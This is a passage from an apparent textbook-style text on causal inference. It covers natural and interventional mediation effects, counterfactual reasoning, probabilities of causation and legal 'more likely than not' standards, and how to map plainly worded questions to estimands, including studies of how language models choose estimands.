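Cross-world independence fails more predictably when the treatment affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so that we can ignore severity, and suppose headaches (L) affect both aspirin use and recovery. The graph has arrows from the drug to headaches, aspirin and recovery, from headaches to aspirin and recovery, and from aspirin to recovery:

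- L = f_L(X, U_L)
- M = f_M(X, L, U_M)
- Y = f_Y(X, L, M, U_Y)

Recovery on the drug, Y_{1,m}, depends on L_1, the headaches the patient would have on it. Aspirin use off the drug, M_0, depends on L_0, the headaches the patient would have off it. L_1 and L_0 share the background term U_L, so Y_{1,m} and M_0 are generally dependent even if all the background terms are independent. Recording headaches does not solve this, because each record contains only one of L_1 and L_0.

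Numbers make the problem concrete. Say half the patients have headaches whether or not they are on the drug, and 80% of people with headaches take aspirin, against 20% of people without. Off the drug, half of all patients recover regardless of headaches and aspirin. On the drug, 80% recover, except that a headache without aspirin lowers this to 20%. Two different models fit these facts:

- The drug has no effect on anyone's headaches. It then has no effect on aspirin use either, so its whole effect of 0.24 is direct.
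- The drug cures everyone who has headaches and causes them in everyone who does not. If patients on the drug took aspirin as they would off it, 40% of them would have a headache and no aspirin, compared with 10% in the first model. E[Y_{1,M_0}] would be 0.56 instead of 0.74, and the NDE would be 0.06.

The two models agree on every record and every trial, so the NDE is not identifiable. The controlled direct effects are still identifiable, and in both models they are 0 without aspirin and 0.30 with it.

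Natural effects can be computed from data under stronger assumptions. Andrews and Didelez show that a linear model is enough, because L_1 − L_0 is then the same for everybody and L_0 determines L_1. It is also enough that the drug's direct effect on each patient does not depend on the level of the mediator. We can also change the question and treat headaches and aspirin jointly as the mediator. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006) suggest this for graphs of the same shape in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*. They consider the natural direct effect undefined in these graphs if aspirin is the only mediator, because they find it ambiguous whether the direct effect begins before or after the headaches.

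### Do natural effects have empirical content?

Robins and Sander Greenland defined the same quantities in 1992 under the names "pure" and "total" effects, and argued that data could not identify them without further assumptions. Robins, Richardson and Didelez have since objected more broadly that if no experiment on the treatment and mediator could contradict a statement about Y_{1,M_0}, it is unclear what we learn about the world from it. Didelez and colleagues accept natural effects as empirically meaningful only when someone can describe an intervention that would produce them. One example is a placebo trial, where everyone gets an identical tablet and the psychological effect of being treated arises in the same way for all. Another is a study that sends managers real CVs with the applicant's sex changed.

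*A First Course in Causal Inference* states the objection using the philosopher Karl Popper's test, which treats a statement as metaphysics if nothing could falsify it. Ordinary potential outcomes partly pass, because a trial can falsify a claim about the average of Y_1 or of Y_0. Claims about the nested outcome Y_{1,M_0} fail, except for trivial ones such as that it is either 0 or 1.

Pearl and Robins also disagree about what a causal graph means. Pearl reads it as a set of equations with independent background terms, which implies cross-world independence whenever the graph contains only a treatment, a mediator and an outcome. Robins reads the same arrows as claims about one intervention at a time. Robins and colleagues point out that "this is the true causal graph" has no truth value until we say which reading we mean. A test question that supplies only arrows and probabilities is ambiguous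 in the same way. For the clinic, the NDE is 0.08 on Pearl's reading and somewhere between −0.17 and +0.23 on Robins's.

Pearl replies that people can judge such independences sensibly only by thinking about the mechanisms that produce them. An analyst can check his condition on a graph by erasing the arrows that leave the treatment and the mediator, then seeing whether the covariates block every remaining path between mediator and outcome. In the clinic no path remains. In the version with the hidden trait, a correctly drawn graph would show the trait as a common cause of aspirin use and recovery, and the check would fail. The graph makes the assumption easier to think about but not testable, because an analyst unaware of the trait would leave it out and no trial of the drug and aspirin would reveal the mistake.

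Pearl also defends the estimands by pointing to their uses, such as predicting how well the drug would work without its side effect. He noted in 2001 that one could represent removing the side effect by adding a variable for its mechanism, but he considered this unnatural. Robins and Richardson built their alternative on the idea of adding such variables.

### Splitting the treatment

Their approach, now known as separable effects, divides the treatment into components that someone could administer separately. Robins and colleagues give the example of cigarettes, assuming that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure and that the other toxins do not affect blood pressure. Y_{1,M_0} is then the outcome for a person who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes, and the mediation formula predicts the heart attack rate from data on ordinary smokers and people who quit. Once such cigarettes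 are on sale, a trial can check the prediction.

In the clinic example, a separable direct effect compares a version of the drug that doesn't cause the extra aspirin use with no drug at all. The formula predicts a recovery rate of 0.50 on the new version, against 0.42 without any drug. If the hidden trait exists, a trial of the new version would find 0.56, showing that the prediction was wrong. Separating the components therefore lets a future trial test an assumption that was previously untestable, though the assumption may still be false.

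We estimate the effect of a modified treatment, so the answer is only as useful as the modification is realistic. In the headache example, the manufacturer would have to know which ingredient causes the headaches. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, think splitting a treatment into components may be reasonable for vaccines, where one constituent provokes immunity and another causes side effects, but more contentious for other treatments. A treatment-induced confounder also complicates the definition. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, describe three versions, depending on whether the confounder responds to the "direct" component, the "indirect" component or a third one.

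### Drawing the mediator at random

Randomised interventional effects keep the treatment whole and change what happens to the mediator. Instead of giving each patient on the drug the aspirin that this patient would take off it, we draw a level at random from the distribution of aspirin use off the drug, among patients with the same covariates. If G_x′ is the random draw for treatment x′, the direct effect is E[Y_{1,G_0} − Y_{0,G_0}] and the indirect effect is E[Y_{1,G_1} − Y_{1,G_0}]. No cross-world assumption is necessary, because the draw is independent of everything else about the patient. With a recorded treatment-induced confounder and no other confounding, each mean is

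E[Y_{x,G_x′}] = Σ_m Σ_l E[Y | x, l, m] P(l | x) P(m | x′)

In the original clinic, the interventional direct effect is 0.08, the same as the NDE. It is still 0.08 with the hidden trait, which is correct because assigning aspirin by lottery breaks the link between the trait and who takes aspirin. In the headache example, the interventional direct effect is 0.15 in both models and the interventional indirect effect is zero, yet the drug's total effect is 0.24. The two effects sum to 0.09 less than the total because aspirin helps patients on the drug only if they have headaches, and a lottery gives it to many who don't.

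Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proves a more serious limitation, which is that the interventional indirect effect can differ from zero even when nobody recovers because of aspirin that the drug led them to take. This can happen when the drug makes some patients take aspirin that does nothing for them, while aspirin helps other patients whose use of it the drug does not change. In Miles's construction, which uses a treatment-induced confounder, the interventional indirect effect can come arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25. VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such cases and considered them extremely unusual. Miles answers that excluding them requires an extra assumption, and that most assumptions that would exclude them also identify the natural effect.

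The interventional effect therefore measures the result of a policy that shifts the distribution of the mediator, and is weaker evidence about mechanism. Nabi and Benkeser doubt that such policies are often realistic, since doctors rarely assign a mediator at random.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

No alternative has replaced natural effects. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored by assay limit* (2026) calls the cross-world assumption the most heavily criticised of those it needs, but keeps the NDE and NIE because they are still widely used to describe how an effect arises. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (November 2026) also assumes cross-world independence, while acknowledging that data cannot verify it.

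Breum and colleagues found that if an unmeasured variable confounds the mediator and the outcome, neither natural nor separable effects are identifiable, and the tightest bounds from a trial that randomised only the treatment are the same for both. Splitting the treatment addresses the objection to cross-world quantities, but it does not remove the need for data on confounders.

Nabi and Benkeser propose that a natural effect could describe a single world if patients had a "susceptibility marker", a trait present before treatment that determines what value the mediator would take. In a vaccine trial with infection as the mediator, the marker would identify people who would catch the disease if unvaccinated. If people without the marker never become infected and unvaccinated people with it always do, the marker equals M_0. The NDE is then an average of two controlled direct effects, one for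 people with the marker and one for people without it. Researchers could test parts of this account if they could measure the marker, but Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that its conditions are plausible in most settings.

The conditions also restrict which effects the marker can represent. A marker can equal M_0 only if the treatment never switches the mediator on. This is reasonable when the treatment is a vaccine and the mediator is infection, but false for the clinic's drug, which increases aspirin use. For the drug, a marker equal to M_1 is possible, but it yields the other pair of effects (0.14 direct and 0.04 indirect), so the NDE of 0.08 still has no single-world interpretation.

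## Counterfactual questions about particular cases

Asking what would happen if patients stopped taking a drug differs from asking whether a particular patient, who took the drug and recovered, would have recovered without it. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with Juanita, a 55-year-old woman considering the cholesterol drug Lipitor. Before taking it, she can compare forecasts of her risk of diabetes with and without the drug. If she takes it for three years and develops diabetes, she can ask whether the drug was the reason. More facts about what happened to her may not answer that question, because she does not know what would have happened without the drug.

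The effect of treatment on the treated also depends on what would have happened to people under a treatment they did not have. But it is an average over everyone who had the drug, whatever their outcome. To answer Juanita's question, we also have to take her outcome into account, because it is evidence about how she responds to the drug.

### Abduction, action and prediction

If we know a model's equations, we can answer such a question in three steps:

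1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the case's background terms.
2. Action: replace the equation for the treatment with the hypothetical value, as in any intervention.
3. Prediction: solve the altered equations with the inferred background terms.

Suppose a patient's wellbeing score Y depends on a drug X and on the number of aspirin tablets M:

M = X + U_M

Y = M + 2XM + U_Y

One patient took the drug (X = 1), took three tablets and scored 15. What would the score have been without the drug? In the abduction step, 3 = 1 + U_M gives U_M = 2, and 15 = 3 + 6 + U_Y gives U_Y = 6. The action step sets X to 0. The prediction step then gives M = 0 + 2 = 2 and Y = 2 + 0 + 6 = 8, so the drug raised this patient's score by 15 − 8 = 7.

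Three shortcuts give wrong answers. Suppose the average patient has U_M = 1 and U_Y = 4. Skipping abduction gives 5, the average score without the drug. Subtracting the ATE, which is also 5, from this patient's score gives 10, but the drug has a larger effect in people who take more aspirin. Leaving aspirin at three tablets gives 9, but this patient would have taken only two without the drug.

A single observation was enough here because we could solve each equation for its background term. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) prove that for a broad class of equations with this property, the counterfactual outcome is a function of the observed values. They also trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on linear examples. The networks learned to infer the background term and reuse it.

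When the outcome is yes-or-no, many background values are usually compatible with what was observed. For a clinic patient who took the drug and recovered, abduction gives a probability for each of these values, so the counterfactual answer is also a probability. That probability depends on the equations, as the two versions of the clinic described earlier show. The single-number clinic uses one random number per patient for recovery under every condition (and another for aspirin use), while the separate-draws clinic makes an independent draw for each condition.

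Of the 264 patients who recovered on the drug, 192 were severe cases, so in both clinics such a patient has a 73% chance of being a severe case. In the separate-draws clinic, the recovery gives no other information about how the patient would have done without the drug. Without it, 78% of severe patients and 38% of mild ones fail to recover, so the probability that this patient would not have recovered is 0.727 × 0.78 + 0.273 × 0.38 = 0.671. In the single-number clinic, recovering on the drug is also evidence of a low number, which would have helped without the drug too, so the probability is 0.432. We could not tell from any record or trial which of the two answers is right.

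### Why experiments do not settle it

A simpler pair of models shows that the difficulty is general. In both, U and the treatment X are independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. One model sets Y = U, and the other sets Y = X xor U, which means Y is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1.

| | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1) under do(X=0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P(Y=1) under do(X=1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
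| ATE | 0 | 0 |
| Y_0 and Y_1 if U = 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Y_0 and Y_1 if U = 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Share of people whom treatment changes | none | everybody |

Under do(X=1), the xor model makes Y the opposite of the fair coin, so Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting Y from outside does not distinguish the models either, since X remains a fair coin in both. Without any intervention, each combination of X and Y has probability 1/4 in both models. The models therefore agree on every observation and every experiment involving X and Y.

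If a person has X = 1 and Y = 1, then under Y = U, U must have been 1, and Y would also have been 1 without treatment. Under Y = X xor U, U must have been 0, and Y would have been 0 without treatment. The probability that the treatment made the difference is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, so experiments on X and Y cannot determine it.

The two models are the extreme cases of a pattern that Dawid and Musio describe. A trial measures the share of people with Y_1 = 1 and the share with Y_0 = 1, but not the share with both. This leaves one number undetermined, the share of people whose outcome depends on the treatment. In the coin models it can be anything from 0 to 1. For the clinic's drug, a trial would show recovery rates of 0.60 and 0.42. These rates are compatible with a drug that changes the outcome for 18% of patients and with one that changes it for 98%, helping 58% and harming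 40%.

Experiments can determine some counterfactual probabilities but not others. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* gives a complete procedure for deciding which ones, given a causal graph.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Jin Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study three quantities of this kind, which Pearl had defined a year earlier:

- The probability of necessity, PN = P(Y_0=0 | X=1, Y=1). This patient took the drug and recovered. How likely is it that the patient would not have recovered without it?
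- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y_1=1 | X=0, Y=0). This patient did not take the drug and did not recover. How likely is it that the drug would have led to recovery?
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y_1=1, Y_0=0). What share of all patients would recover with the drug and not without it?

Lawyers and epidemiologists usually want the PN, since they start from an injury or a disease and ask what caused it. A policymaker assessing how dangerous an exposure would be for people who are still healthy wants the PS. Climate researchers use the same terms. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) explains that a necessary cause is required for the event, though other factors may be required too, while a sufficient cause produces the event but may not be required for it.

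The PNS counts everyone whom the drug helps. Each of them has either taken the drug and recovered or gone without and stayed ill, so

PNS = P(X=1, Y=1) × PN + P(X=0, Y=0) × PS

The ATE is the PNS minus the share of patients whom the drug harms, meaning those who would recover only without it. An ATE of 0.18 could mean that the drug helps 18% and harms nobody, or that it helps 40% and harms 22%.

### Limits on the answer

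Data can put bounds on the PN, although they do not determine it. Suppose we have both the clinic's records and a trial of the drug. If we combine them, as we did for the effect on the treated, we find that 150 of the 500 patients on the drug would have recovered without it. With the drug, 264 of the 500 recovered and 236 did not.

We do not know which patients those 150 are. If they are all among the 264 who recovered, the drug caused the other 114 recoveries, and the PN is 114/264 = 0.432. The PN cannot be lower than this, because at most 150 of the 264 would have recovered anyway. If the 150 are all among the 236 who did not recover, the drug harmed them and caused all 264 recoveries, so the PN is 1.

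Tian and Pearl's bounds express this count as a formula. The PN is at least

[P(Y=1) − P(Y_0=1)] / P(X=1, Y=1) = (0.534 − 0.42) / 0.264 = 0.432

and at most

[P(Y_0=0) − P(X=0, Y=0)] / P(X=1, Y=1) = (0.58 − 0.23) / 0.264 = 1.33

with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. For the PS, the corresponding limits are [P(Y_1=1) − P(Y=1)] / P(X=0, Y=0) = 0.287 and, after the same replacement, 1.

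To derive the bounds, Tian and Pearl listed the eight combinations of treatment, Y_1 and Y_0, required their probabilities to match both the records and the trial, and found the smallest and largest values of the PN that remained possible. The bounds are therefore sharp, meaning that they cannot be narrowed without further data or assumptions. If treatment is confounded, neither records alone nor a trial alone puts any limit on the PN.

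Using severity narrows the range. Of the 100 mild patients on the drug, 72 recovered, and 62 would have recovered without it. Only 28 did not recover, so at least 34 of those 62 are among the 72 who did. At most 38 of the 72 would therefore not have recovered without the drug. Among severe patients, this could be true of all 192 who recovered, so the upper limit is (38 + 192)/264 = 0.871.

The lower limit stays at 0.432 because the clinic's drug increases recovery in both severity groups. Dawid and Musio prove that a covariate like severity raises the lower limit only if the treatment increases the chance of the outcome in some groups and reduces it in others.

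Kuroki (2012) had also used covariates to derive narrower bounds in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them when only part of the causal graph is known. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends the formulas for the bounds from yes-or-no variables to treatments and outcomes with any number of values, and *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that those formulas are sharp.

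### Monotonicity

The ranges become single values under monotonicity, the assumption that Y_1 is never below Y_0. For the clinic, this means that the drug never prevents a recovery that would otherwise have occurred. The 150 patients who would have recovered without the drug must then all have recovered on it, which leaves 114 who recovered because of it. The PN therefore equals its lower limit of 0.432, and the PS and the PNS also take their lowest values.

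| | From the trial and the records | Also using severity | Also assuming monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| PNS | 0.18 to 0.494 | 0.18 to 0.43 | 0.18 |
| PN | 0.432 to 1 | 0.432 to 0.871 | 0.432 |
| PS | 0.287 to 1 | 0.287 to 0.870 | 0.287 |

If the drug never harms anyone (monotonicity), the PNS equals the ATE, but the PN and PS still differ from it because they apply to smaller groups. The PN is the effect on the treated divided by the treated patients' recovery rate, 0.228/0.528 ≈ 0.43. The PS is the effect on the untreated divided by the share of untreated patients who did not recover, 0.132/0.460 ≈ 0.29. The ATE, 0.18, is therefore less than half the probability that the drug made the difference for a treated patient who recovered.

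Data can refute monotonicity but cannot prove it. If monotonicity holds, the overall recovery rate in the records must lie between the two rates in the trial. The clinic's rates meet this condition, since 0.534 is between 0.42 and 0.60. But the separate-draws clinic has the same rates, even though its drug stops 14% of patients from recovering. Monotonicity is true in the single-number clinic, which is why abduction gave 0.432 there.

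Questions about the PN or the PS, such as those Chen and colleagues put to language models, generally have a single numerical answer only if they include a monotonicity assumption or the full equations. Otherwise, the right answer is usually a range.

### "More likely than not"

In 2014, more than three thousand women in the United States sued Pfizer, saying that Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio explain that the women had to establish both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it did so in the individual case. The court found for Pfizer. It considered the general claim arguable only for the highest dose and held that the women in the two test cases had not shown that the drug caused their diabetes.

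In individual cases, courts often apply a "but for" test, which asks whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's action. The standard of proof in civil cases is "more probable than not". Pearl, in *A Note on Causes of Effects*, connects the test to the probability of necessity (PN), so a claimant needs a PN above one half.

Courts have often used a simpler rule that the exposure must at least double the risk. If nothing confounds exposure and outcome, the PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. An RR above 2 therefore guarantees a PN above 0.5. But a PN above 0.5 does not require an RR above 2, because 1 − 1/RR is only a lower limit unless monotonicity holds. When the RR is 1.5, a claimant's PN may still be well above 0.5.

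Suppose an insurer applies this standard to the clinic's drug and agrees to pay the maker only for recoveries that, more likely than not, would not have happened without it. For a recovered patient of unknown severity, the PN is between 0.432 and 0.871. This range includes 0.5, so the data do not settle whether the insurer should pay. If we assume monotonicity, the insurer would not have to pay. For a severe case, the recovery rates of 0.48 and 0.22 give an RR of 2.2 and a PN of at least 0.54, so the insurer must pay with or without monotonicity. For a mild case, the PN is between 0.14 and 0.53. Whether a recovery meets the standard can therefore depend on what else we know about the patient.

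Tian and Pearl invented a lawsuit in which the experimental evidence alone is badly misleading. Mr. A chose to take a painkiller and died. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 not given it. The manufacturer argues that the drug barely matters, and in the trial 1 − 1/RR is only 0.125. Outside the trial, where people chose whether to take the drug, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died.

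Together, the two sets of figures prove that the drug killed Mr. A. According to the trial, 28 of those 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug, and the PN is 1. Terminally ill patients avoided the drug, which made it look safe in ordinary use. The numbers are contrived, as Tian and Pearl admit, and with real samples this small, chance alone could produce the same pattern.

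Mr. B, who has not taken the drug and has survived, is thinking of starting. His risk is the probability of sufficiency (PS), which here is the probability that the drug would kill someone who has survived without it. It lies between 0.2% and 3.1%, and it equals the lower bound if the drug never prevents a death. The death rates of 0.2% among users and 1.6% in the trial don't measure his risk, because neither is specific to people who survived without taking the drug.

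### Can anyone test such statements?

Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objected that we can never observe counterfactual outcomes or check the assumptions we make about them, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. In the coin models, for example, someone who assumes Y = U will conclude that the treatment never affects the outcome, and someone who assumes Y = X xor U will conclude that it always does, but no trial of the treatment can show which of them is right. Dawid held that two models should lead to the same inference if observation cannot distinguish them.

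Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied to Dawid that scientific laws imply counterfactuals all the time. We can use Ohm's law to calculate what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current, although nobody can run two currents through it at once. Pearl also argued that untestable assumptions do no harm if the conclusion that rests on them has no practical consequences, and that if it does have consequences, we can test the assumptions by seeing whether those consequences occur.

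Pearl's example is a person who takes aspirin, finds that their headache has gone, and wonders whether the aspirin was the reason. He interprets this as a prediction that aspirin will help the same person next time. We could test this by following many people through repeated headaches and seeing whether those who once recovered after aspirin benefit from it more often than average.

Repeated trials would distinguish the coin models if each person kept the same value of U. Under Y = U, a person's outcome would be the same with and without treatment, and under Y = X xor U it would switch every time. But if each occasion involves a new toss, repeating the trial on one person is like testing new people, and the models remain indistinguishable. So the reply depends on background terms staying constant. Tian and Pearl consider this reasonable for machines and roughly right for a patient's genes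 and physical characteristics, but less so for economies. Dawid and Musio think it is usually more appropriate to treat potential outcomes as varying from one occasion to the next. In any case, no one can repeat the trial for Mr. A, and a court wants to know about his death rather than about future patients.

In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), Dawid says he had already argued in his 2000 paper that some form of counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable for questions about the causes of an outcome, though not for predicting the effects of a decision. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he said that he had not managed to escape counterfactuals and that this annoyed him. Pearl grants that many questions about effects need no counterfactuals, but in *Causation and decision* (2022) he argues that banning them would still rule out the probabilities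 of causation and much of mediation analysis.

Dawid also objects that "what would have happened otherwise" may not describe one definite situation. In Dawid and Musio's example, US states sued tobacco companies for hiding the dangers of smoking and claimed the extra cost to their health services. If the companies had told the truth, more people would have quit and lived longer, and their care might have cost more. The claim seems to require a world in which people were healthier but died at the same age, and Dawid and Musio see no scientific reason to choose that world over the one in which they lived longer.

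In the clinic, the PN similarly depends on what the hypothetical patient shares with the real one. If they share only severity, and chance decides the rest afresh, the PN is 0.671, as in the separate-draws clinic. If they share every background factor, the PN may be anywhere from 0.432 to 0.871. Dawid and Musio use essentially the same bounds as Tian and Pearl but call them an "interval of ambiguity". Pearl holds that the patient's background factors and the equations determine what would have happened, so the width of the interval reflects only our ignorance of them. Dawid and Musio hold that part of the width may remain however much we learn.

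## From a question in words to an estimand

People usually ask whether a drug helps without naming an estimand, so we have to infer which one they want from their wording and from how they plan to use the answer. The eight questions below are about the invented clinic, where doctors give the drug mostly to severe cases and the drug leads more patients to take aspirin.

| Question | Estimand | Value | What decides it |
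|---|---|---|---|
| Do patients who take the drug recover more often than those who don't? | Conditional difference | −0.012 | "patients who take": patients as they are |
| Would giving it to everyone help? | ATE | 0.18 | "giving it to everyone" |
| Would giving it to severe cases help them? | Conditional ATE | 0.26 | "severe cases" |
| Did it help those who took it? | ETT | 0.228 | "help", with "those who took it" |
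| How much would it help if the hospital banned aspirin? | CDE(0) | 0.05 | one aspirin level for everybody |
| How much would it help if it no longer changed anyone's aspirin use? | NDE | 0.08 | each patient's own untreated aspirin use |
| Does it work through aspirin? | NIE | 0.04, or 0.10 by the other convention | "through" |
| This patient took it and recovered. Would they have recovered without it? | PN | 0.432 to 0.871 that they would not | a known treatment and a known outcome |

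Four tests, applied in this order, tell these questions apart:

1. Observed or set? If we are only describing patients as they are, the estimand is an association. If we are supposing that someone gives or withholds the drug, it is causal, and the other tests apply.
2. For whom? The average may cover everybody, the treated, the untreated or a subgroup such as severe cases.
3. By which route? Unless the question singles out a path, the effect includes all of them. If it does single one out, we need to know what happens to the mediator.
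4. Given which facts? If we already know how a case turned out, we have to use that outcome as evidence about the case.

In the first test, the verb often matters more than the tense. "Did those who took it recover more often than the others?" and "Did it help those who took it?" are both about past events, but the answers are −0.012 and +0.228. "Help", "cause" and "prevent" are used to compare what happened with what would have happened if the treatment had been set differently.

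The fourth test depends on both what a fact is and when it holds. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents UniCo, a program that generates training questions of 18 types. It can make an interventional question and a counterfactual one from the same three variables. The interventional question sets the treatment and then considers cases with a certain characteristic. The counterfactual question starts with cases already observed to have that characteristic and asks what would happen "if we were to force" the treatment on them. When a language model rewrites these questions as stories, it is instructed to keep words such as "force" because they indicate the causal operation.

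Suppose we ask what share of the clinic's patients who take aspirin would recover if everyone had the drug. If we first give everyone the drug and then select those who take aspirin, the answer is 70%. If we first select the 400 patients who take aspirin now and then give everyone the drug, the answer is 67% in the single-number clinic and about 65% in the separate-draws clinic. Those 400 are mostly severe cases, and in the separate-draws clinic some of them would not take aspirin once they were on the drug. If we select severe cases instead, 48% recover with the drug in either order, because the drug cannot change severity.

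The direction of a question also matters. The PN is the probability that the patient would *not* have recovered without the drug, so the answer to the last question in the table is "yes" with a probability of only 0.129 to 0.568. The CauGym sample question discussed earlier gets the direction wrong by attaching the right number to the wrong answer.

### Wordings that leave the choice open

The "if" in "If a patient takes the drug, is she more likely to recover?" can mean either that the treatment is observed or that it is set. An insurer making forecasts needs the conditional difference, −0.012, while a doctor who is deciding whether to prescribe the drug and doesn't know how severe the patient's illness is needs the ATE, 0.18.

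"The effect of the drug" is clearly causal, but it doesn't specify which patients. Researchers usually mean the ATE when they use the phrase unqualified, so 0.18 is a reasonable answer if it is stated with the words "across all patients". It would be the wrong answer for a manager who wants to know what the clinic would lose by withdrawing the drug from its current users (0.228) or gain by offering it to the other patients (0.132).

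"How many patients recovered because of the drug?" has two causal readings. One is the net gain, which is 114 recoveries among the patients on the drug. The other is the number of patients on the drug who recovered and would not have done so without it. That number is the probability of necessity (PN) multiplied by the 264 recoveries on the drug, and it could be anything from 114 to 230. The two counts are equal only if the drug never prevented a recovery. "Because" can also introduce a reason for believing something, as in "she is probably a severe case, because she is on the drug". In the clinic, a patient on the drug has a 0.8 probability of being a severe case, although the drug does not make anyone's illness severe.

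The answer to "Does it work through aspirin?" is yes, since the indirect effect is positive under both conventions. The answer to "How much of the benefit comes through aspirin?" is 22% if we mean what the extra aspirin would add without the drug, and 56% if we mean how much of the benefit we would lose if the drug stopped changing aspirin use. The word "through" doesn't specify which comparison is meant, so it is clearer to ask "What would the extra aspirin do on its own?" or "What would we lose without the extra aspirin?"

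"Direct effect" is the most ambiguous of these phrases if nobody states a mediator level. In the clinic example, it could mean 0.05 (nobody takes aspirin), 0.20 (everybody takes it), 0.08 (each patient takes it as they would without the drug) or 0.14 (each patient takes it as they would with the drug). An analyst might also use the name for a regression coefficient of 0.116 or 0.097, neither of which equals any of these four effects.

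If a question's wording does not determine the estimand, something less relevant, such as the programming language, may. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked an AI agent for average marginal effects from survey data. For the same research question, the agent reported individual-level effects on every run when it worked in R, and population-level effects when it worked in Python. Both analyses were defensible, and Nesta attributes the difference to the most popular software libraries in each language.

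Dai and colleagues compare seven earlier sets of causal questions and mark five of them, including CauGym and the benchmark that Chen, Peng and colleagues built, as containing ambiguous questions. A model that gives a defensible answer to an ambiguous question can still be scored as wrong.

### Name the reading, ask, or give several values

Different interpretations of a causal question often give the same answer, so there is no need to ask which one the speaker meant. In a linear model without interaction, all versions of the direct effect are equal. In a trial that assigns the drug by coin toss, the conditional difference, the ATE and the ETT are equal.

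If the readings differ but one is standard or clearly fits the purpose of the question, the model need only answer that one and name it. "Averaged over all your patients, the drug adds 18 recoveries per hundred" is slightly longer than "the effect is 0.18", but it lets the reader object if they meant something else.

A clarifying question is worthwhile when the possible readings lead to different decisions. With the earlier threshold of 15 extra recoveries per hundred patients, the ETT supports keeping the drug, but the effect on the untreated does not support extending it. A good assistant should therefore ask whether the clinic is considering keeping the drug or extending it. Asking "do you mean the ATE or the ETT?" would be less useful to a manager who doesn't know those terms.

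When nobody can reply, as in an automated analysis, the assistant can give two or three labelled values. It should choose the ones that could affect the decision, because listing every estimand for the clinic would not help the manager.

A follow-up question can clear up which quantity a speaker means, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about that quantity's value. If someone clarifies that they want the PN, the answer is still a range, because the records and trials do not determine it. Only more data or stronger assumptions can narrow that range.

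### When only the purpose reveals the estimand

Zhang and Coston tested how language models handle a request that names an outcome to predict but leaves the estimand implicit (*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, 2026). In each of their three settings, officials want to predict how people would fare without an intervention so they can decide who should get it. But the past records include people who received the intervention, which may have changed their outcomes. Zhang and Coston call this problem decision dependency.

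T is the past decision, X is a person's recorded features, and Y(0) is the outcome without the intervention (Y_0 in the clinic's notation). The target is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention for people with those features. A model trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under officials' past decisions.

In the clinic example, 62% of mild cases and 22% of severe ones would recover without the drug. In the records, which include patients on the drug, the rates are 64% and 42.8%. Suppose the clinic gives the drug to anyone whose predicted chance of recovery is below 40%. The right target to predict is recovery without the drug, and using it would get every severe case treated. If the clinic predicted the recorded outcomes instead, it would treat nobody, because past treatment raised the recorded recovery rate for severe cases above the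 cutoff.

If the recorded features include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, the correction is simple:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T=0]

So we can train on untreated people alone, provided there are some with every combination of features for which we want predictions. Zhang and Coston accepted two other methods. One trains on everybody with T as a predictor and sets T to 0 when making predictions. The other trains on untreated people with inverse-probability weights.

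The three settings were:

- Child welfare: hotline workers decide whether to open an investigation, which may lead to services for the family. The outcome is whether anyone refers the child again within six months. The records are synthetic, and about 51% of the cases were investigated.
- Healthcare: a health system enrols patients in a care-management programme, and the outcome is their later cost. About 0.9% of the patients are enrolled.
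- Employment: an agency enrols people in job training, and the outcome is their later earnings. About 9.9% are enrolled.

Each request described the data, showed ten sample rows and asked for Python code. Zhang and Coston sent it to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in late September. The first set ranged from small models such as GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the second included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model answered every version of the request 30 times, for 9,240 responses in all. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses without running the code. One of the researchers also graded the main sample of responses from the newer models by hand, and the two sets of grades matched on whether the code had the right target in 104 of 105 cases.

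The seven versions differed only in a hint at the end. In child welfare, the hints were:

1. No hint. The request is for a model of re-referral that will help identify high-risk children and inform future screening decisions.
2. Context. Investigation may protect children, and the finished model cannot use the screening decision because workers make it after seeing the prediction.
3. Context and target. The same, but the aim is now to find cases at high risk "under screen out", meaning without an investigation.
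4. Context and detailed target. The same again, with "high risk" defined as a high risk of re-referral if the case is screened out.
5. Estimand and assumption. The formula for the target, with an instruction to assume that the recorded features remove all confounding.
6. Procedure. An instruction to train only on cases without an investigation, with the reason.
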